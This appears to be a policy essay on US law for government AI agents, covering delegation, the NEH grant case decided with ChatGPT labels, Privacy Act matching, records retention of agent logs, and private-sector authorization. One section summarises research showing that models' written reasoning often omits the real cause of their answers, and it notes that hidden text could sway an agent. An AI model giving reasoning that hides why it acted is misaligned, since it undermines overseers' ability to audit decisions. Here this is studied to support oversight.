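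An AI agent resembles both a subordinate and an outsider but is neither. It works under the agency's instructions, as a subordinate does, but the agency can't discipline it or put it under oath. Its advice may also reflect preferences other than the agency's, as an outsider's might, because the vendor trained it and can replace the model. The ban on rubber-stamping is easier to apply than the distinction between subordinates and outsiders, because it depends on what the agency did, not on who or what advised it.

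A related doctrine restricts giving government power to private parties. The Congressional Research Service (2026) traces it to *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and mine workers negotiate wages and hours that would bind the rest of the industry. Four years later, the Court upheld a system in which coal boards proposed prices and a government commission made the decision. Buying software differs greatly from what either law did, but the objection in *Carter Coal* to businesses regulating their rivals would be relevant if an agency used one company's model to score bids from that company's competitors and accepted the scores without reviewing them.

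Even a lawful delegation can change who is really in control. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* points out that when decisions about war pass to people below the defense secretary, control moves from civilians to the military. The article also suggests that presidents may one day delegate such decisions to AI systems.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025, the government ended more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants worth over $100 million. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the terminations unlawful. She permanently blocked the government from enforcing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026).

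Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, ran the process. Fox pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The answer had to start with yes or no and fit in 120 characters. ChatGPT flagged a project to digitize old Boston Pops concert tapes because it would share "valuable cultural heritage". In all, 1,057 grants were terminated because they were identified as related to DEI. The government couldn't identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale.

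Congress had given authority over the grants to NEH's chair, then Michael McDonald. His name was on the termination letters, but Fox drafted and sent them. McDonald asked for some grants to continue, and the DOGE employees refused. He wrote to them that "it's your decision", and later couldn't explain why some grants survived and others didn't. McMahon called his signature "simply a fig leaf" and found that DOGE had no legal power to make the decision.

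The government also argued that any discrimination in the labels came from ChatGPT and not from the government. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", so its classifications were the government's own. She found that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection.

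The ruling is the clearest recent support for the tool view, but it doesn't establish that an agency may never let software decide. Two human employees took over McDonald's power, and their decision would have been just as unauthorized if they had sorted the grants by hand. The ruling is also one trial court's decision, which other courts may decline to follow.

### Cutting a benefit after a data match

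The Privacy Act applies more specifically to the benefits agent than any of these doctrines. Congress amended it in 1988 to protect people whose records agencies compare by computer. The U.S. Code calls such a comparison a "matching program", a term that covers comparing record systems to check whether someone still qualifies for federal benefits. The agent does this when it compares declared income with another agency's wage data.

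The agent makes 100,000 computerized lookups a year to check continuing eligibility. That seems to outweigh the objection an agency might raise, that the agent looks up one person at a time, as a caseworker would, and never compares whole databases.

The two agencies first need a written matching agreement, which their Data Integrity Boards, panels of senior officials, have to approve. Then the agency may not reduce a payment because of a match until it has done the following:

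1. It has independently verified the information. Where applicable, this means confirming the amount of the income, whether the person actually had access to it, and when.
2. It has sent the person a notice with its findings and explained how to contest them.
3. It has waited for the program's response period to end, or 30 days if the program has none.

Suppose a recipient declared $1,400 a month and the wage database shows $2,100. The agent can find the mismatch and ask the employer for pay slips on its own. If the employer replies that the recipient earned $1,400, the case should end. If the employer confirms $2,100 and the agency mails its notice on June 1, the 30-day rule bars the agency from lowering the payment before July 1.

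So the agent described at the start, which enters the lower amount and then writes to explain, would break the law even when its figures were right.

| Step | Can the agent complete it alone? |
|---|---|
| Compare the incomes | yes, under an approved agreement |
| Collect pay slips | yes |
| Verify the findings | no |
| Send the notice | yes, after verification |
| Lower the payment | yes, after the waiting period, if the findings still stand |

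The Act requires "the agency" to verify the findings and doesn't mention a human, so an agency could argue that its AI agent verified the income by reading the pay slips. But if the agent wrongly decided that two records belong to the same person, it is likely to repeat that mistake when it checks the result, which makes the check hard to call independent. The safer reading is that a caseworker has to confirm the findings from evidence outside the match. A caseworker who only looks at the same wage record before clicking "approve" hasn't verified the findings.

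### Exceptions to the matching rules

Several exceptions could remove these protections:

- An agency may compare its own record systems with each other, as long as it isn't trying to take action against federal personnel. If the benefits agency kept the wage data itself, the matching rules wouldn't apply.
- Law-enforcement agencies may match records after opening an investigation of a named person.
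- The text published by the Department of Justice exempts some matches of tax information, including those for tax administration and for intercepting refunds. An ordinary benefits check doesn't qualify just because the wage figure came from a tax return.
- Statistical matches are exempt if nobody uses them to decide an individual's case.
- Inspectors general, and agencies working with them on audits or investigations, are exempt under a 2016 law. The health department has its own exception for finding fraud, waste and abuse.

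A Data Integrity Board can also waive verification, but not the notice, when the data are limited to who received a federal benefit and how much, and the board is highly confident that they are accurate. The waiver could cover data on a veteran's pension but not on wages. An agency may act before the notice period ends if public health or safety is at risk, but a $700 difference in income is unlikely to create such a risk.

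The Act protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents. Where it doesn't apply, the Constitution may still require a hearing. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that the government must give welfare recipients a hearing before ending their aid.

### Whether a signature is enough

In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) takes the NEH ruling as evidence that courts can deal with government AI under existing law. Language models are tools, arbitrary decisions are unlawful whoever drafts them, and accountable officials must be able to review the work meaningfully. If checking a model's output is impractical, the agency may have to do the task another way. Ascher does suggest using language models to review literature, set out competing views and find weaknesses in draft rules.

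The problem extends beyond grants to regulations. Ascher and a co-author, Lewis, wrote on the legal blog Notice & Comment about a DOGE proposal to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026, saving "93% of Man Hours". At that pace, an official could hardly read the rules before signing them. The expected surge of rules had not arrived when Ascher and Lewis wrote.

The opposing worry is that a valid signature makes a software decision look like an official's, and that courts rarely examine how a signed decision was made. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute over livestock fees, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the official must consider the case personally, though assistants may sift and analyze the evidence. When the case returned in 1941, the Court said that the agriculture secretary should never have been questioned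 about how he reached his decision. Judges will therefore usually assume that an official considered the case personally.

The NEH plaintiffs overcame that assumption because they had unusually good evidence: McDonald's email, sworn testimony and a spreadsheet with a column of ChatGPT's reasons. Ascher calls such open evidence of discrimination extremely rare. Scholarly associations backed the plaintiffs, who still waited 13 months for a ruling. Someone who loses $200 a month in benefits would see only a letter with an official's name at the bottom, and is unlikely to get that far.

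Existing law seems adequate on who must decide but weak at detecting when nobody did. The personnel office's hiring memo takes the right approach by focusing on what officials do rather than who signs. McMahon's reasoning suggests two practical tests, both of which McDonald failed: whether the official could have refused, and whether they can explain why one case came out differently from another.

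The Privacy Act avoids some of this difficulty because it requires a specific check before an agency cuts someone's benefits. It is much easier to establish whether anyone confirmed a person's income with the employer than whether an official truly considered the case. If Congress wants people to keep control over other decisions that AI agents prepare, requiring a similarly specific check would work better than requiring another signature.

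## Records of what an agent did

A caseworker who confirmed someone's income with the employer can prove it later only if the agency kept the pay slip or a note of the call. The benefits agent's work needs the same kind of evidence. The Federal Records Act is the main law on keeping that evidence. Congress last rewrote the law's definition of a record in 2014, when software rarely decided cases.

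### What counts as a federal record

Under the U.S. Code's *Definition of records*, recorded information in any form is a federal record if an agency made or received it under federal law or in the course of public business, and preserved it, or should have, as evidence of the agency's activities or because the information is valuable. The Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, can decide whether something is a record, and that decision binds every agency.

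The U.S. Code's *Records management by agency heads; general duties* also requires each agency head to "make and preserve" adequate documentation of the agency's decisions and essential transactions. The documentation must include the information needed to protect the legal and financial rights of people the agency directly affects, such as benefits recipients. An agency therefore can't excuse a missing explanation by saying that its AI agent never recorded one.

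An agency may destroy a record only when a retention schedule approved by the National Archives allows it. General schedules cover records that many agencies have, and each agency writes its own schedules for the rest, including benefit case files. According to the eCFR's *Federal Records; General* (2009), staff must treat a record that has no schedule as permanent until the Archives approves one.

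The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) allows early destruction of two kinds of records:

- Transitory records are those the agency needs only briefly, generally for less than 180 days. Staff can destroy them when the need ends.
- Intermediary records exist only to create a later record, like a file that loads data into another system. Staff can destroy them once the later record exists or the business need ends, whichever comes later.

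Neither category covers a record that the agency needs for a legal or fiscal obligation or as evidence of decision-making. This excludes much of what an agent produces in the process of reducing someone's payment.

### The memo of August 21, 2026

More than 3.4 million people across government were using AI under GSA's discount deals in May, according to an official cited in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026). If every prompt were a record, agencies would have an enormous number of records to manage. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August, explains how to decide whether a prompt is a record.

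Its central rule is that using AI does not by itself create a record. The answer depends on what the agency does with the material:

- whether it used the material in official business
- whether it relied on the material in a decision
- whether staff circulated it
- whether it became part of the agency's systems
- whether the agency controls it
- whether the agency has a business or legal reason to keep it

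The Archives assigns no weights to these factors and leaves the decision mainly to each agency. It also refers agencies to the eCFR's *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009), under which staff who can't clearly determine whether something is a record should treat it as one. The memo doesn't repeat this rule.

The memo lists five common uses of AI: answering research questions, summarizing documents, writing first drafts, transcribing or summarizing meetings, and revising documents. Each begins with a person's request and ends with text for that person. The benefits agent, by contrast, might open a case because the wage database posted a new figure, and it changes a payment without anyone typing a prompt. The National Archives limited the memo to existing uses and may add guidance as new ones emerge. But Pentagon staff had been building what the department called agents since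 March, so agents were already known by August.

The omission matters most for audit trails, which are logs of people's queries and the results they get. The National Archives considers such a log a personal file if an employee keeps it only as a memory aid. An agency's log of everyone's AI use doesn't become a record just because it is kept inside the AI system, but it does become one if, for example, the agency captures it to investigate an employee.

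This is sensible for a chatbot, because a future auditor doesn't need to see ten questions that an employee tried for a white paper before changing the topic. Under the same approach, the benefits agent's log might become a record only after someone suspects a mistake. Until then, the agency could delete it without a schedule, even though a recipient may not complain until a year later. The exception for personal files also doesn't apply, because an agent's log isn't anyone's memory aid.

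### Logs that the vendor holds

The National Archives also advises that an agency has not necessarily "received" information just because a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively stores it. The agency receives the information when it downloads or otherwise captures it in its own system and uses it officially. An agency that leaves an agent's log on the vendor's servers could therefore conclude that it has no record to manage.

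The older regulation makes that conclusion risky. Under the eCFR text, agencies must ensure that contractors performing agency functions document their work, and contracts must give the government ownership of the necessary records and require their delivery. Data created for the government's use and under its legal control are federal records, wherever they are stored. How these rules apply to an agent again depends on whether it is a contractor or a tool. The regulation clearly applies if the vendor runs the agent and delivers finished decisions, but if the vendor only supplies software, the agency has to document the decisions itself.

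The contract should require the vendor to deliver each case's log before deleting its own copy. OMB's contract rules let vendors keep agency data only when reasonably necessary, so a vendor that deletes logs promptly may be doing what the agency asked.

### Gaps in the schedules

According to the memo, no general schedule covers two kinds of AI records: policies on an agency's use of AI, and data kept only to train AI. Agencies can propose their own schedules for these. Commercial models such as Gemini are not records unless an agency significantly modifies them.

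The National Archives said it was considering new general records schedules. In June, its *GRS Status Updates* (2026) put the usual wait for a new schedule at nine months to a year or more and listed no AI schedule in progress. None appears among the schedules the agency approved between September 18 and December 4.

### The benefits agent's trail, item by item

Suppose a caseworker has confirmed an income, the notice period has ended, and the agent lowers the payment on April 5, 2027. The table shows how the memo's factors and the schedules apply to the material the agent generates. "Case file" means the retention period in the agency's own schedule for benefit cases, which varies by program.

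| Item | Probably a record? | How long to keep it | What the memo leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | yes, once saved in an agency system and used | case file for the assignment; no obvious general schedule for standing instructions | whether standing instructions are policy or technical documentation |
| Plan | yes if a caseworker reviews it, otherwise uncertain | case file if it helps explain the decision | whether the agent's own reliance on it counts |
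| Data queries | yes if the results support the cut | case file | results the agent read and ignored |
| Tool calls | yes if they are the only evidence of an action | until another system records the same fact, otherwise case file | calls that failed |
| Messages to other agents | yes if they affected the decision | case file if its schedule covers them, otherwise permanently for now | whether a message between programs counts as circulated |
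| Payment change | yes | case file or payment schedule | little |
| Letter | yes | case file | little |

The last two rows are easy because the agency took an official action that affected someone's money. The schedule for the finished product applies, and the National Archives treats the use of AI as secondary. The agency should still file the letter with the case rather than leave it in the agent's mailbox. Under the usual email schedule, agencies keep most employees' messages for seven years and support staff's for three, and the June draft of the National Archives' *GRS 6.1, Email and Other Electronic Messages Managed Under a Capstone Approach* (2026) would leave both periods unchanged. But an agent has no position, and the schedule sorts mail by the position of the official, employee or contractor who holds the account.

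Staff could more easily make a mistake with the wage query. They should keep the wage figure even after the payment has changed, because it is evidence of the decision. If the other agency later corrects its database, the agent's copy may be the only proof of what the agent saw. Staff might think they can delete the figure because the National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) gives copies of another agency's electronic records, received for input into a system, as an example of intermediary records.

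Results that the agent ignored are harder to classify. Under the memo, query results that the agency never acts on are likely non-records. But suppose the agent opened a letter in which the employer explained that $700 of the month's pay was a one-off bonus, and then disregarded it. That letter would be the best evidence that the cut was a mistake.

It is similarly unclear whether the agent's plan is a record. The regulation treats working files as records if staff circulated them for official purposes and they contain unique information that helps explain a decision. A plan that a caseworker approved would meet both conditions. If the agent wrote the plan and carried it out alone, the plan resembles the uncirculated rough notes that the memo treats as non-records. But the agent relied on the plan, and reliance in decision-making is one of the memo's factors. The agent's reliance should count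 as the agency's, since the judge in the humanities grants case treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's.

Most successful tool calls need little attention. When an agent changes a payment, for example, the payment system records the new amount, so the agent's instruction is probably an intermediary record. A failed call leaves no such record in the other system. If the agent tried 40 times to open an unrelated person's file and was refused each time, the agent's log might be the only record of what it was trying to do.

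Messages between agents fit the rules worst. The eCFR definition of electronic messages covers systems for communicating "between individuals", and the draft email schedule excludes messaging built into a larger system. But the statute covers recorded information in any form, so these messages can still be records. Suppose an identity-checking agent tells the benefits agent that two wage records belong to the same person, and the benefits agent acts on this. The message is evidence of a decision, so it can't be transitory or intermediary. Unless the agency's case-file schedule covers the message, staff have to treat it as permanent, even though they may destroy the letter to the benefits recipient after a few years.

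### Whether the log is the documentation the law demands

There is a strong argument that the agent's log is a record as soon as the agent writes it, because the agency has to document its decisions well enough to protect the people they affect. The agency can ask a caseworker about a decision later, but when an agent does the work, only the log connects the figure in the wage database to the new amount in the payment system and shows the order of events. *Navigating the Future of Federal Recordkeeping*, an opinion piece on the contracting site OrangeSlices AI, goes further and proposes that agencies using models for eligibility screening also keep version histories, test results and the reasons for each change.

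Critics usually object that keeping everything costs too much, and the government's experience with security logs supports them. In 2021 OMB ordered agencies to keep large amounts of log data. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that 20 of 23 agencies missed the deadline, according to the Government Accountability Office, and that the data became expensive to keep. OMB rescinded the order in May 2026. Vought's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) explained that retaining so much data without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

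However, those logs covered whole networks. If the benefits agent's text log averaged one megabyte per case, 100,000 cases a year would take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop, so storage is a weak objection for this agent. Staff time is a better objection, because someone has to find, read and redact the logs when people ask for them. Timothy Kootz, a State Department official, said in Federal News Network's *Agencies look to AI, automation amid growth in digital records* that information was already growing too fast for people and traditional processes to keep up.

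Privacy is a more serious objection to keeping the logs. An agent that confuses two people with similar names copies a stranger's wages into the recipient's log, and the agency may keep them for years. The Privacy Act requires agencies to keep only information about people that is relevant and necessary to their work. Deleting the stranger's wages would protect the stranger but destroy the proof of the mistake. A reasonable compromise is to keep the log, let only appeals staff and auditors open it, and delete it once the recipient can no longer challenge the decision and the records schedule allows.

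### Whether written reasoning explains an action

Even a complete log might not explain the agent's decision. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers have tested whether this text gives the real reason for the action.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin et al. (2023) gave models example questions whose right answer was always "(A)", then asked them new questions. The models chose "(A)" more often, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

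Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to questions and looked at cases in which a hint changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

The evaluation group METR (2025) found a more encouraging result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It made the hints so complicated that a model could use them only by working through them in writing, and the written reasoning then almost always showed that the model had used them. The models in all these tests are now old, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current ones. The difference between easy and hard hints is likely to last longer, because a model needs to write out its reasoning only when it can't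 do the work without writing.

This suggests that the benefits agent's written reasoning is fairly good evidence of how it spread irregular income over several months, because that takes many steps. It is weaker evidence of why the agent decided that two records belonged to the same person, because the model can make that judgment without writing out any steps and justify it afterwards. If hidden text in an employer's letter influenced the agent, the reasoning may not mention the letter.

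The agency should therefore separate what ordinary software recorded from what the model wrote about itself. A log entry showing that the agent opened a file at 10:42 is evidence that it did, while the model's statement "I checked three sources" is only a claim, which staff can compare with the log. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA similarly treats the output of AI that helps monitor networks as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events, and wants agencies to preserve the link between that output and the original record.

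A better way to find the cause is to rerun the case. Staff can remove the employer's letter, run the agent several times, and see whether it still cuts the payment. They need the original inputs, the standing instructions and the same version of the model. But an unmodified commercial model isn't a federal record, so records law doesn't require anyone to keep old versions, and vendors regularly withdraw them. An agency that wants to rerun old cases has to negotiate continued access to those versions in the contract.

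### Security logs, information requests and lawsuits

Even if the agency decides that the agent's log isn't a record, other laws may require it to keep the log or hand it over.

The OMB memo that Vought signed in May requires most civilian agencies to keep security logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The logs have to help staff determine which identity performed an operation and what it opened, changed or destroyed. Logs of the April 5, 2027 payment change must stay searchable until October 5 and retrievable until April 5, 2028. They would show that the agent's account read a wage record and then changed the payment, but they don't have to show how the agent interpreted the record.

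Agencies also have to set up this logging for each product. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* explains how customers can log prompts, outputs and tool calls. It recommends keeping the logs for 90 to 180 days for analysis, with longer storage set separately. An agency that kept logs for only 90 days would fall short of OMB's minimum.

OMB's minimum also differs from the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 3.2* (2023), under which agencies must destroy cybersecurity event logs when they are 30 months old. A log of the April change would reach that age on October 5, 2029. Vought's memo expressly leaves records schedules in force, but the 30-month item refers to logs required by the order that OMB has rescinded, so it isn't clear whether the item covers logs created since. In June the Archives was still drafting a replacement, so 30 months is the safer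 choice for now. The same schedule requires agencies to keep access logs for highly sensitive systems for six years after the account closes, and each agency decides which of its systems are that sensitive.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request agency records. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), material is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controlled it when the request arrived. The agent's log could pass this test even if the agency had classified it as a non-record. The agency could withhold other people's incomes under the personal privacy exemption. It might also try the exemption for internal deliberations, though it is unclear whether a model's reasoning counts as deliberation by officials. Recipients will often do better to request their own files under the Privacy Act.

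The Freedom of Information Act doesn't require an agency to keep a log in case somebody asks for it. An agency that dislikes scrutiny, or lacks the staff to redact files, therefore has a reason to call logs non-records and delete them early. Once a request is pending, the agency can't lawfully delete the records it covers. The National Archives gives one example of keeping AI material because of information requests: an agency might preserve the prompts its staff used to search for requested records, so that it can later prove the search was adequate.

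Courts impose a stricter duty. A party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic information, whether or not it is a federal record. If the party destroys the information to keep it from the other side, a judge may tell the jury to presume that it was unfavorable to that party. The Archives' memo expressly does not cover this duty, so an agency that followed only the memo could delete a log that a court expects it to have.

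A duty to preserve records also overrides their normal deletion date. Federal email rules, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *What are the additional requirements for managing electronic mail records*, already require recordkeeping systems to be able to pause the disposal of records. If the recipient's lawyer writes to the agency in March 2028, staff have to freeze the log before the retrieval period ends in April. They also have to tell the vendor, whose contract may otherwise require it to delete the data.

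### What records law stops an agent from doing

Recordkeeping duties mostly require evidence of an agent's actions and don't restrict the actions themselves. An agent could log every step, comply with the Federal Records Act and still lower the wrong person's payment. A missing log doesn't automatically invalidate a payment cut, although a court may overturn a decision that the agency can't explain.

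Recordkeeping duties can delay an agent's deployment because agencies have to plan for records when they design a system. The eCFR's *What other records management and preservation considerations must be incorporated* requires them to build the necessary controls into the system. If the benefits agent can't export its log, the agency should fix that or choose another product. The authorizing official could make a working export a condition of the authorization to operate (ATO).

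Deletion is the one ordinary action that records law directly restricts. An agent told to free up storage might remove duplicate files from old cases. Under the regulations, each copy may be a record, depending on how staff used it, so deleting one could be unlawful even if the original survives. The agency can prevent this by denying the agent permission to delete, or by having ordinary software check the records schedule and any freeze before anything is deleted.

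Some officials want agents to take on more of this work. J.D. Smith, a records official at the Defense Department, told the Federal News Network panel that AI could identify and file records and carry out preservation freezes, while people shift to overseeing it. This could well work better than relying on overworked staff who file records late or not at all. But the agent that files the records shouldn't be the one that made the decisions, because a single fault could then both cut someone's payment and discard the evidence.

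## Whether these rules could govern agents outside government

A private insurer can use an AI agent without an authorization to operate (ATO), a chief AI officer or a records schedule. Suppose the insurer sells long-term disability insurance, which replaces part of the wages of someone too ill to work and usually pays less if that person earns money. Its agent compares the earnings a claimant reported with payroll data, recalculates the monthly payment and lowers it. The benefits agent does nearly the same job, and either agent could mistakenly attribute someone else's wages to the claimant.

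Two separate claims connect the federal rules to such a company. Spillover is the prediction that federal buying changes what vendors sell to everyone. Transfer is the recommendation that private users of agents should need similar permissions. Even if every vendor adopted federal terms, the insurer could still switch on its agent without asking anyone. A legislature could require the insurer to seek permission whether or not federal buying influenced the market.

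### How far federal buying reaches

The best precedent for federal purchasing rules spreading beyond government is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, writes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) that vendors had to document their products' compliance, and that other large buyers began asking for the same documents. Vendors then found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions.

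Federal contract terms can also reach a contractor's suppliers, so a model developer may end up following them without signing a federal contract. The Energy Department's 2026 clause on "unbiased AI" binds subcontractors at every tier. Even without such a clause, a contractor has good reason to pass the terms on, because it can face a fraud claim if its AI supplier's failure makes the contractor's certification false.

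Tillipman expects the same to happen with a June 2026 executive order that lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order calls this voluntary and rules out a licensing system. But an agency could give a bidder a better score for taking part, and later make participation a condition of bidding. FedRAMP similarly began as White House guidance, became a practical necessity, and was then written into statute. The prediction is plausible, but examples like FedRAMP may make it seem more likely than it is, because frameworks that became requirements are easier to remember than those that faded away.

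Some governments now openly aim to use their procurement rules to influence how companies behave beyond government contracts. In his March 30 order, California Governor Gavin Newsom called public procurement one of the most powerful tools for shaping market behavior, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026).

Spillover may not work as well for agents as it did for accessibility, for two reasons. First, accessibility spread because one product was cheaper than two, but cloud vendors have often built separate government versions, and OpenAI's government version of ChatGPT lacked the agent features that its commercial customers had. A limit on agents could easily stay inside the government version. Second, a large customer can spread bad rules as easily as good ones. Axios noted in March that the Pentagon's contract requirements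 can become de facto rules outside the military, and the Pentagon had been demanding fewer limits on AI. Spillover is therefore not an argument for applying government rules to agents elsewhere.

### The argument for transfer

The case for putting private agents under similar rules needs five premises:

1. Permission should attach to a specific use, because the same agent can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another.
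2. A named person should accept the risk in writing, so that somebody answers for it.
3. That person, or someone above them, can withdraw the approval.
4. Other users can reuse much of the assessment, which keeps the cost bearable.
5. The assessment measures the harms that agents cause.

If all five premises hold, a company should need authorization before an agent takes actions that seriously affect people. The last premise matters most, because without it the company would have a procedure for approving agents but would base its approvals on the wrong evidence.

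### Permission for each use

Companies can't realistically authorize every agent one by one. Pentagon staff built 103,000 agents in under five weeks, and employees of a large bank or retailer could do the same. Requiring a separate authorization file for each agent would either stop people from using agents or produce files that nobody reads.

Private rules should require specific permission only where an agent affects someone's money, job, health or liberty, and let a general approval of the platform cover other uses. An agent that summarizes an insurer's meetings, for example, would need no further permission. Much would then depend on how each use is classified, and US agencies have argued that systems are not high-impact because a human reviews their output. The approach would work outside government if private rules copied the wording of Canada's directive, which covers software that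 assists a decision as well as software that makes it.

### A signature from someone who gains from the risk

The requirement that a named person accept the risk is harder to apply outside government. An agency official accepts risk for an institution that exists to serve the public, whereas the insurer's officer would accept a risk that falls on claimants while the company keeps the savings.

Suppose the agent handles 20,000 claims a year and cuts 1,000 monthly payments by an average of $700, 20 of them wrongly. The wrong cuts take $168,000 a year from claimants, but they appear as savings in the company's accounts. An officer whose bonus depends on the cost of claims has little reason to look for them.

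The law already addresses conflicts of interest in private benefit decisions. In *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Glenn* (2008), a dispute over disability benefits, the Supreme Court held that an insurer that both decides claims and pays them has a conflict of interest, which courts should weigh when they review a denial. Federal law also requires employer benefit plans to have a "named fiduciary", someone with a legal duty to act in the interest of the plan's members, so the private sector already has named people who answer for decisions about benefits.

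If the officer signed a document stating that 2% of the agent's payment reductions are wrong, the signature would add evidence, and the company could not later tell a court that it didn't know. But the premise holds only if the signer's pay doesn't depend on the savings. A government benefits office under orders to cut spending has a similar conflict because it also gains from wrong reductions, though no official there personally receives a share of the savings.

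### Withdrawing an approval

An official can withdraw an ATO in a day, but an organization that depends on the system may be unable to stop using it. FedRAMP's reviewers distrusted a Microsoft product, but FedRAMP approved it, largely because agencies already relied on it. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Pentagon commanders had come to rely heavily on Claude. The Post reported that, because of this reliance, the administration would use government powers to keep Claude until a replacement was ready if Anthropic told the military to stop using it.

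Within a year or two, a disability insurer could dismiss the examiners who used to check earnings. Withdrawing the AI agent's approval would then leave payments unreviewed.

The company can avoid this by planning for a partial withdrawal, in which the agent can no longer change payments but still prepares files for people to decide. It would have to keep enough examiners to do that and occasionally practice the switch. Companies will probably skip this unless a rule or contract requires it, because it costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. The premise is true in an agent's first months but becomes less true the longer the agent runs.

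### What GovRAMP has shown about reuse

State governments are the best test of whether one assessment can serve many users. GovRAMP is a nonprofit that does for state and local governments roughly what FedRAMP does for federal agencies. In April, GovRAMP (2026) listed 11 states among its users, including Texas, Arizona and Massachusetts. Georgia is also introducing the framework, partly to reduce repetitive reviews, according to the Georgia Technology Authority's *GovRAMP Adoption*.

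Nevada made GovRAMP mandatory for cloud services that handle state data, starting in July 2026. The state's chief information officer, Timothy Galluzi, said that "cloud security can’t be negotiated one contract at a time". The State of Nevada's *Nevada Mandates GovRAMP* (2026) sets out the levels.

| Status | Controls checked | Time needed | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressing Snapshot | 40 | enroll within 45 days of winning a contract | GovRAMP staff |
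| Core | 60 | 12 months | GovRAMP staff |
| Ready | 80 | 12–18 months | outside assessor |
| Authorized | more than 300 | 18–24 months | outside assessor |

A vendor can reuse its status with every agency in Nevada's executive branch. A small company can also win a contract first and improve afterward, which helps competition more than requiring full certification before the first sale. But a vendor may hold residents' data for a year or more before any outside assessor reviews the vendor.

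State and federal governments only partly reuse each other's security authorizations. A vendor with a FedRAMP authorization on the older route still has to start a fast-track process in Nevada within 30 days of winning a contract. According to GovRAMP, FedRAMP's rules for its entry-level Class A have recognized GovRAMP as an alternative framework since July. That helps a vendor get started but doesn't qualify it for the class that a benefits agent would need.

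The only published measure of results is encouraging but weak. GovRAMP (2026) followed 181 cloud providers over seven quarters and found that they improved their performance on security controls by 40–60% in their first year. Providers that stayed for at least four quarters had pass rates 50% higher than those that left early, but this may be because the weaker companies left. The announcement doesn't compare these providers with similar companies outside the program. GovRAMP also measured passed controls rather than breaches, and published no figures on cost or competition. The results suggest that regular checks get vendors to meet the requirements being checked, which is useful if those are the right requirements.

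As with reuse between agencies, the insurer could reuse evidence about the vendor's security, but not about how well the agent matches payroll records.

### What CMMC has shown about assessors

The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a closer precedent for regulating private companies, because it examines contractors' own computer systems. It grew out of a 2010 executive order on sensitive but unclassified information. In its first phase, the department can require contractors to assess themselves. From November 10, 2026, many would also need an assessment by an independent firm, according to Alspach (2026) in *CMMC*.

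In July the department suspended that second phase and began a 60-day review, saying that prohibitive costs and a shortage of assessors were driving small contractors out (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*). Two months earlier, experts had said that the program had only around 100 assessors and needed thousands (Host, 2026, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*). By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the program (Federal News Network, 2026, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*).

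Self-assessment is a poor substitute for outside checks. Two industry surveys in August found that contractors were growing more confident of their compliance but less able to prove it, according to *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026). Still, the program changed behavior even without the outside checks. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, an assessment firm, had achieved the second-level certification or were still working toward it. Companies that sell compliance work have an interest in both findings, and a firm that answers such a survey probably cares more about security than one that doesn't.

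There is no good measurement of CMMC's effect on breaches, and no public count of the small suppliers it is said to have driven out. But the shortage of assessors is reason enough for caution. A rule requiring every company to hire an assessor for every serious use of an agent would create far more demand than CMMC did, for a skill that fewer people have. The rule would have to start with a few kinds of decisions, such as cuts to insurance benefits, and expand as more assessors became available.

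### What the assessments measure

GovRAMP and CMMC, like FedRAMP, assess how well an organization protects information, not whether an agent lowers the right payments. The fifth premise is false as a description of these certifications.

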